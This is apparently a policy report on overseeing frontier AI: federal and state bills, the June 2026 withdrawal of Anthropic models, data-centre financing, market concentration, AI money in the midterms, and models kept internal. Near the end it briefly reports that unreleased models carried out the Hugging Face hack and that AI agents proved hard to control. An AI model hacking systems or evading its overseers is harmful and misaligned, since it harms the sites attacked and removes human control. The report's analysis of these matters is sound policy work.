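*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. Laws with this requirement do not limit compute or construction. SB 53, for example, uses its compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only to decide which models it covers.

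SB 53 might still affect the pace of AI indirectly, because California can fine developers that break their own frameworks. If a company promised to pause training when a model showed a certain dangerous ability, the state could enforce that promise. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would pay for about 26 kW of data-centre capacity at Epoch AI's rates, enough to run about 20 H100 chips.

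### The June action against Anthropic's models

The federal government can move much faster than these laws suggest. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that for months Trump administration officials dismissed the national security risks of AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. That changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cybersecurity abilities, in April. In June an executive order set out a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

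On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary framework works as a licensing system in practice.

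The episode shows that a national government can remove a frontier model from the market without new legislation. The department had to deal with only one company, which could switch off its own service, whereas a halt to construction would involve hundreds of owners, builders and local authorities.

The 19-day withdrawal is weaker evidence that the government can slow AI development. Withdrawing a model cuts off its users but leaves the developer with its chips, staff and the model. The company could use some of the chips that had served those users for research, though it would lose revenue. Over a long withdrawal, that loss could reduce its later spending on compute, but 19 days is too short to make much difference.

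The action also depended on the judgement of officials who had published no clear rules for it. In November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still keeping the details secret. Officials can withdraw a restriction as quickly as they can impose one, and outsiders cannot judge either decision without knowing the criteria.

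### Faster building, stricter checks on models

The same administration is trying to speed up construction. A July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, and to make federal land available. Most private sites need few federal permits, so the executive order mainly helps projects on federal land or with federal funding. FERC's June 2026 orders on grid connections affect many more sites.

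FERC issued those orders six days after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The two policies are compatible if the government wants American companies to build powerful AI quickly but also wants to check each model before the public gets it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But faster building gives those developers more compute for research, so the models will be more capable and auditors will have less time between them.

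### Three federal bills on models

The first serious attempt at a national law on frontier models was the Great American AI Act, a draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this ban would make it do more harm than good.

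*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

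By early December there were two stronger proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the state laws and the moratorium.

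| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Limits on compute | Limits on construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | Safety frameworks, faster incident reports | None | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | None | None |
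| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent evaluation | None | None |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before release | None | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards | Possible, through limits on inputs | None directly |
| Moratorium Act | Bill | Halt until safeguards pass | Stops new capacity, not use of existing chips | Complete halt |

The MONITOR Act would write the administration's informal approach into law as a licensing system. Like the June action, it would apply when a developer wants to release a model. A developer could still train a more capable model and use it for internal research without a licence. If licences were slow to arrive, developers would have more reason to keep their best models for internal use.

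The SAFE AI Act would partly close that gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as release. The evaluators would work inside the companies, with the legal backing that evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI lack. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It provides for civil penalties and emergency orders against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

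### SAFE AI's limits on growth

One provision of the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

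Limits on capabilities would be hard to enforce, because a developer finds out how capable a model is only after training it. CAISI could forbid the model's use, but the developer would already have it. A model could also exceed the limit on one test but not on another, just as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

Limits on inputs could apply before training begins. The most obvious input is compute, and it matters which compute the limit covers. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, halving the growth of all R&D compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. If the limit covered only training runs and experiments kept growing as before, progress would fall to

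(0.5 + 0.95) / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 74%

of its previous pace, using their estimate of 0.95 for the relative effect of experiments. A limit on training runs alone would therefore achieve about half as much. Under either limit, companies could still build data centres and use the extra chips to serve customers.

The evaluators inside each company could check a limit on R&D compute, but they would need a fixed definition of research, as with Larsen and Dean's cap. The draft seems to have companies set their own bounds, so the provision would achieve little unless CAISI could reject overly generous ones.

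Most of the law's measures would also start late, 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028. At present rates, time horizons would by then have grown 32-fold and the largest training runs about 11-fold, so a growth limit would start from a much higher level.

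Congress could bring the limits on compute into force sooner than the other rules. Safety standards for models require new tests and agreement on what counts as dangerous, but companies should already have the records needed to check whether they comply with a limit on compute.

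## Do investors and financial supervisors act as a check?

Investors could limit the build-out, which Congress has not done. Several of the largest companies now spend more on it than their businesses bring in, so they depend on banks, bond buyers, insurers and private lending funds for the rest. If those investors lost confidence, construction would slow without any new law. Financial supervisors, such as the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, can also influence how much banks lend.

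### Where the money comes from

Five companies plan to invest up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. The table also includes Oracle, using a figure from Calcalist for Oracle's latest fiscal year. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

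| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | When spending overtakes operating cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Early 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | No estimate | Negative |
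| Oracle | $55.7 billion | Already has | Negative |

The dates come from Epoch AI, which fitted trends to company filings up to early 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, the combined capital spending of the five companies other than SpaceX would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Spending overtook cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than their own trends implied, though one quarter can be unusual.

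These companies can report large profits even when their free cash flow is negative, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use. They then have to cover the cash shortfall by using savings, selling shares or borrowing. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion from shareholders, according to The Decoder.

Bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, raise more money. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies.

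A company can also avoid borrowing by signing a long lease. A developer then borrows to put up the building, and the lender relies on the tenant's promise to pay rent. According to Moody's, a credit-rating agency cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), hyperscalers' leases that were not yet on their balance sheets equalled 113% of their adjusted debt.

Chip suppliers help finance their own customers. AMD, for example, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's chips. Chip makers also often guarantee that chips will keep a certain value, so that lenders will accept them as security. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) relays the Federal Reserve's warning that these "circular" arrangements could leave suppliers much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

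By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). Leases that had not yet started made up $1.3 trillion of this, and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion and Meta's over $800 billion. Some leases run for 30 years, so the total cannot be compared directly with a year's spending. It also includes items unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware, but leaves out existing leases and debt (IT之家, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, 2026).

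The Federal Reserve also arrived at more than $3 trillion, but for seven companies, including Broadcom and Nvidia. Its count covers future leases, guarantees and contracts under which a buyer must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count many commitments twice.

### From lender to tenant

In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in US computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings.

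A group of lenders led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to carry out one deal). The group includes Blackstone and several global banks. AI XPV Platform buys racks of Google's TPU chips, with more than 1 GW of capacity, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders.

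Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The loan has three parts, with different levels of protection.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

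The 2.75-point difference between the interest rates on A2 and B is worth up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise could save at most that much on this part of the loan, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

Repaying the full $34.5 billion over five years would cost $6.9 billion a year before interest. That amount was more than three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2025, but about 15% by May 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

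The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they should have a current record of how many are in place. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. The chips would then go to another user, so a default would hurt Anthropic but would not necessarily reduce the amount of compute in operation.

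Other lenders finance the buildings. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, project companies of the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build 378 MW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings for an initial ten years and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack fails to pay, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

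### Checking Stargate's $500 billion

These loans are a rough check on Epoch AI's cost estimates. The five sites have $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's general estimate for buildings, land and utility works is $12 billion per gigawatt. Developers probably pay some of the difference themselves.

With chips included, Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, equivalent to the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power used earlier. For the 9 GW planned at Stargate's seven sites in April, that gives

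9 GW × $30 billion ≈ $270 billion

This is little more than half of the announced $500 billion. OpenAI's original target of 10 GW would cost $300 billion, still $200 billion less than the announced sum.

On-site power plants explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that a data centre gets all its electricity from the grid, but Epoch AI found in April that at least three Stargate sites would use on-site gas. Those three have about 5.4 GW of planned power in total. If on-site generation added $3 billion per gigawatt, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would account for about $16 billion of the difference.

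Replacing the chips would cost much more, because chips, servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the total cost. A second set for 10 GW would cost about $205 billion, enough to close the gap. But most of the sites will not be complete until late 2028, so few would need new chips by 2029. Chip replacement can therefore explain the gap only if the $500 billion covers a longer period than construction.

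The headline figure could also include interest and running costs, or assume more expensive chips. The simplest explanation may be that $500 billion was a round number for an early-stage programme. OpenAI announced it before construction had begun at six of the seven sites. Whatever the reason, an official who converted $500 billion into power at Epoch AI's rate would expect almost 17 GW, far more than the seven sites are due to have.

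### Have investors slowed the build-out?

Investors have become more nervous. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about AI spending and partly because of a weak forecast from Intel. The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 financial firms and advisers in September and October, and 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

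So far this has not led to lower spending. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The four largest spenders' latest plans total as much as $740 billion. But cancelling projects takes time, so any effect of the autumn sell-off would appear mainly in the plans for 2027.

Oracle has faced the most pressure from investors. Its capital spending rose from 47% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, and Calcalist reported that its shares had fallen 36% so far that year. In response, Oracle has had customers prepay for or supply $75 billion worth of hardware under its large AI contracts, and it plans to use more customer prepayments and supplier financing. It also planned to raise $45–50 billion by borrowing and selling shares. Investor pressure changed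 how Oracle finances data centres, but its effect on how many Oracle builds is less clear.

OpenAI's withdrawal from the Abilene expansion is similarly weak evidence of a market brake, because Microsoft took over the adjacent project.

The AI developers look more vulnerable than the hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025, and OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's 2026 commitment was about twice its annualised revenue in February. Such companies need outside money to keep expanding, so investors could stop the expansion by refusing to fund it.

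Investors have been willing to lend for Anthropic's deals. They arranged much of the financing before the company's revenue surged, and lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of deployments by 2028, for customers including OpenAI. If the 20 GW refers to IT power, the chips and networks alone would cost about $520 billion at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt.

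The study is limited evidence about the whole industry. Anthropic's revenue grew unusually fast, and suppliers guaranteed most of the debt, so lenders were partly judging the creditworthiness of Broadcom and Google. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom's sales would drop just as its customers started to miss payments. Lenders might then stop trusting Broadcom's guarantees when developers needed them most. The study also predates the autumn sell-off.

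At the time of the Federal Reserve's November report, the extra interest that investment-grade companies pay over the US government had changed little since the previous report, and the extra interest for riskier borrowers had risen only slightly. These figures cover companies in general, not just those building AI data centres, but they suggest that lenders had not begun to withdraw.

The amount of money needed may become a limit later. If the five companies' $828 billion grew 70% a year, it would reach about $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $2.4 trillion in 2028. Some banks forecast $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, an increase of only about 21%. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking over other companies' compute, the whole build-out would have to accelerate for them to keep up their pace. Epoch AI thinks that would require dramatic economic changes.

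Even if investors could slow the build-out sharply, they would be a poor safety check because they respond to expected profits. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. More capable models helped to attract customers, and the revenue makes it easier to borrow for more chips. Investors are therefore more likely to stop the build-out if AI disappoints than if it advances faster than governments can manage.

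A crash would also leave finished data centres in place. Their owners could cut prices or sell chips, which would help any developer that still had cash. Companies would have to keep paying for much of the capacity they had ordered, so some construction would continue for years.

### What company filings reveal

Publicly traded companies must report operating cash flow and capital spending to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. They also report future leases and orders, often before construction starts. These reports give an overseer earlier notice of a company's total plans than Epoch AI's satellite-based database does, though not of where it will build.

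The filings are harder to use for comparing companies. Each company defines its commitments differently, and Microsoft's latest figures for purchase and construction orders date from June. Epoch AI's analysis also excludes new finance leases from capital spending, because they require little cash at signing. A company that leased more sites and built fewer could seem to be slowing down even if its computing capacity was growing as fast as before.

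Special purpose vehicles make the debt even harder to trace. Forkast reports that Blackstone is leading early talks on a second package for Anthropic, worth $36 billion, and describes such debt as "structurally invisible" to investors in the company's shares. That is an exaggeration, because US accounting rules generally require a tenant to record what it owes once a lease begins. But the tenant's accounts need not show who the lenders are or how much they would lose in a default.

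None of these filings has to list the chips at each site or show whether the chips are used to train or serve models. The lenders' contracts would be more useful. In the AI XPV deal, the contracts probably identify the racks, their owner, their user and the delivery schedule. A government could require lenders to pass this information to an AI regulator, which would cover some sites that don't use the grid and so fall outside its reporting rules.

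### What central banks have said and can do

The Federal Reserve's November stability report was the first of its recent ones to include a section on data-centre debt. It found that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, related special purpose vehicles, private lending funds and utilities. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles hold the riskier debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that sell-offs can get worse when investors don't know where the risk lies.

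The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank estimates hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This estimate is higher than the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion partly because it includes debt the hyperscalers have already issued.

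Besides issuing warnings, both central banks can test whether banks would survive a collapse in AI investment and require them to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. This requirement makes banks safer but can make loans more expensive. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee keeps one such requirement, a capital buffer, at 2% of banks' risk-adjusted assets. It left the buffer unchanged this autumn while warning about AI and private credit, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports.

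The Bank of England has since announced a cut to banks' overall capital requirements. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that this could let UK banks lend £175 billion more. The cut follows a wider review and is not aimed at AI, but it shows that concern about AI debt has not led to tighter rules on bank lending as a whole.

More expensive loans would not deter a developer that expected its revenue to multiply. A rise of one percentage point in interest on the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site would add $380 million a year, or about 4–5% of the $8.5 billion annual cost estimated by Epoch AI. The lifespan of the chips has a much larger effect on the annual cost, which would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

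Supervisors could have a larger effect by discouraging banks from making these loans at all, but borrowers could then turn to bond funds, insurers and private lenders, over which bank supervisors have less control. A limit on bank lending would work best if it also covered banks' loans to private lending funds, since those funds can pass the money on to data-centre developers.

Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Bank of England has a mandate to slow AI on the grounds that it is becoming too capable. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* page gives its purpose as a safe, flexible and stable monetary and financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes a similar aim for the UK. Both would therefore have little reason to object to the financing of a developer that repaid all its loans, even if it were training a dangerous model.

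AI capability matters to financial supervisors when it threatens banks. The Bank of England's November report mentions recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to control, and treats these as a growing source of cyber and operational risk. The Bank can make banks prepare for such incidents, but it cannot make a developer stop training the models that cause them.

### Would a rescue or guarantee give governments a say?

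Governments often gain influence over companies they rescue. In 2009 the US government forced out General Motors' chief executive and then took a majority stake in the company. But public money does not always bring control. When the government bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it accepted a passive role without a seat on the board.

A government rescuing an AI developer could demand reports on its chips, access for evaluators or a limit on the compute it uses for research. But it might rescue only the developer's lenders, to protect the wider financial system. It could then impose conditions on those banks or insurers without gaining authority over the developer's models. It might also have less money to offer. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

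A rescue would probably come after a crash, when building had already slowed, but a guarantee would come earlier, because lenders want one before they release the money. A government could make the guarantee conditional on the same reports and limits, and withdraw its support for later stages of the loan if the company didn't comply. If the government copied Broadcom's terms instead, it would gain rights over the chips only after a default.

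Guarantees would also make building cheaper, and so probably faster. They would put public money at risk if a developer's revenue fell, so an official who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have to accept that taxpayers might end up paying the developer's debts.

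## Does concentration in a few companies help or hinder oversight?

A rescue or a guarantee would give a government influence over one company at a time. That could still matter a lot, because a handful of companies design, make, own and use most of the world's AI chips. An overseer has few companies to deal with, but each is rich and hard to replace.

### Market shares from chip factory to AI developer

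Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with only one company scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The table applies the index to each layer of the AI chip industry.

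| Layer | Largest company | Its share | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | At least 5,300 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% of compute | Latest estimate | At least 3,600 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google | About 25% of compute | End of 2025 | About 1,200 |
| Frontier development | OpenAI | 28% of the compute used by the five largest developers | End of 2025 | About 2,200 |

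Contract chipmakers produce chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of this market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of China, had 5.9% and 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and other devices, but TSMC makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

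Chip design is the only layer where the leader, Nvidia, seems to be losing ground. In the June quarter, Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier (Chen, 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*). Part of the fall could reflect spending on land and buildings, which operators buy before the chips. But Google's own chips are also gaining. Their shipments rose about 65% in a single quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, and because the newer chips are also faster, the compute shipped doubled (Josh You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Nvidia's share of compute comes from the data behind Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

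Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Legal ownership may be more dispersed than this, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to the technology company even when a developer or outside investors own part of them.

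OpenAI's lead among developers is uncertain, because the estimated range for Google DeepMind extends well above OpenAI's. The five developers together used perhaps half of the world's working compute or less. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a rule for chip owners would apply to their suppliers instead.

### Why a short list of companies helps

Fourteen companies cover most of the supply chain from chip factory to AI model. They are TSMC; the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the chip designers Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon, which both design and own chips; Microsoft, Meta and Oracle; and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The Energy Information Administration's proposed survey would have about a hundred times that many respondents.

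An overseer could start with advanced packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to very fast memory. Epoch AI finds that TSMC essentially controls this step and that only three companies supply the memory. It also finds that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Chips counted at the packaging stage would therefore be almost entirely AI chips, while a count of processors would include huge numbers meant for phones and computers.

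The designers could then report whom they supplied. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes from the company's own disclosures. Those customers would report where they had installed the chips. For each customer, the overseer could check that

chips delivered = chips running + chips in storage + chips resold or scrapped

If an owner left a building out of its report, the right-hand side would be smaller than the left. Such reports would also show how many chips are in storage, which outsiders can now estimate only roughly.

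Resale is the weak point in overseeing AI compute through chip makers, because they record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Assemblers and resellers would have to report too. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite US export controls. That is only about half a per cent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but as many chips as Colossus 1 contained when it was the world's largest AI site.

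A few developers can also agree on restraint more easily than many can. Five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while ten companies form 45. Sam Altman has endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law, so the companies might need Congress to impose the limits or exempt the agreement from that law.

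### Knowledge, location and economic weight

The companies know far more about their compute than any regulator does, and they choose much of what the public learns. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examined sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five emphasised efficiency and clean-energy purchases, but none described a credible cap on total demand. A company can truthfully report using less electricity per calculation even as its total consumption rises.

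Concentration can also limit what an agency publishes. Statistics agencies usually withhold a total if one respondent could subtract its own figure and work out a rival's. With only two or three frontier developers in a category, an agency might withhold even combined figures on compute.

Large builders can bargain with states over where they invest. Many US states exempt data-centre servers from sales tax. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networks for a one-gigawatt site cost $26 billion, so an exemption from a 6% tax would be worth about $1.6 billion. A state willing to give up that much to attract a site is unlikely to risk losing it by asking how the chips will be used. A federal reporting duty would remove this problem within the United States, since a company could not avoid the duty by moving to another state.

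The federal government has its own reasons for caution. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks equalled 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI. Halving it would remove spending worth 0.7% of GDP from an economy that typically grows 2–3% a year. The direct loss of output would be smaller, because many chips are imported and imports do not count towards GDP. But politicians would also have to answer for lost construction work and falling share prices.

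### What campaign money bought in the midterms

Companies and wealthy donors can give unlimited sums to super PACs, US campaign groups that may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

Two rival networks supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

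Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Almost 30% of the cycle's AI money went to this race, though both main candidates wanted safer AI.

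The largest spending on a competitive general election also failed. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the sum at nearly $4.1 million. By White's figures, at least seven candidates who had received AI money lost competitive general elections, including Graham. Together they had received under $8 million, only a tenth of the spending. White's headline result, that the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of twelve competitive races, mostly reflects cryptocurrency money.

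The industry may have influence even if it loses close races. Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups use this tactic to reward loyal politicians and improve their own win rates. The largest of those networks won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donations to safe seats do not change the results, but the recipients may be more willing to take the donor's call when a bill is being written.

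The industry could also afford to spend much more. The $79 million is less than an hour of the capital spending that five of the largest builders plan for 2026. But money seems to do little to overcome voters' anger about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats win. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Some AI groups had already begun to change tactics because of opposition from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

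These results are weaker evidence about issues that voters do not follow. Few people will choose a candidate based on how a federal bill defines research compute. In Brussels, Microsoft and an industry lobby group did not have to win an election to secure the clause that keeps data on individual sites secret.

### Who decides what the largest systems are for?

Companies decide which models to train, who may use them and for what, within the limits of a few laws and contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic refused on safety grounds to give way in a dispute with the US Defense Department. The department then cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

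If Anthropic had been the only supplier, it could have overruled an elected government on a military question by refusing. A second supplier prevented that, but also meant that one company's safety limits had little effect. More competition would make such refusals even less effective. Congress could pass a law defining which military uses are acceptable, and that law would bind every supplier.

Companies have also chosen which organisations get a powerful model first. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI was preparing to offer a similar model to a few companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Selective access can give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. But a hospital or small company outside the chosen group has to wait, with no right to appeal.

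Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives asked the government to replace case-by-case decisions about access with rules. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned that developers might game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

### If the strongest models stay inside

If a company never releases its best model, there is no outside access to dispute. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using a "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model was exploratory, and it improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6 earlier in the year.

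By November the gap had grown. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

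Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse by customers, but the model could still do harm. Unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

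A developer could keep earning income from older models while using its strongest one internally to help its researchers build a successor. At the present pace of progress, internal models a year ahead of the company's public ones would have time horizons ten times as long. Outside researchers would be studying the older models, and officials might underestimate what AI could do.

The company could also sell the model's results without selling access to the model. For example, Mills describes offering the model's abilities through products for businesses, science and mathematics. The company would then choose which diseases or engineering problems to tackle with the most capable AI, and could enter other industries with a tool its competitors could not buy.

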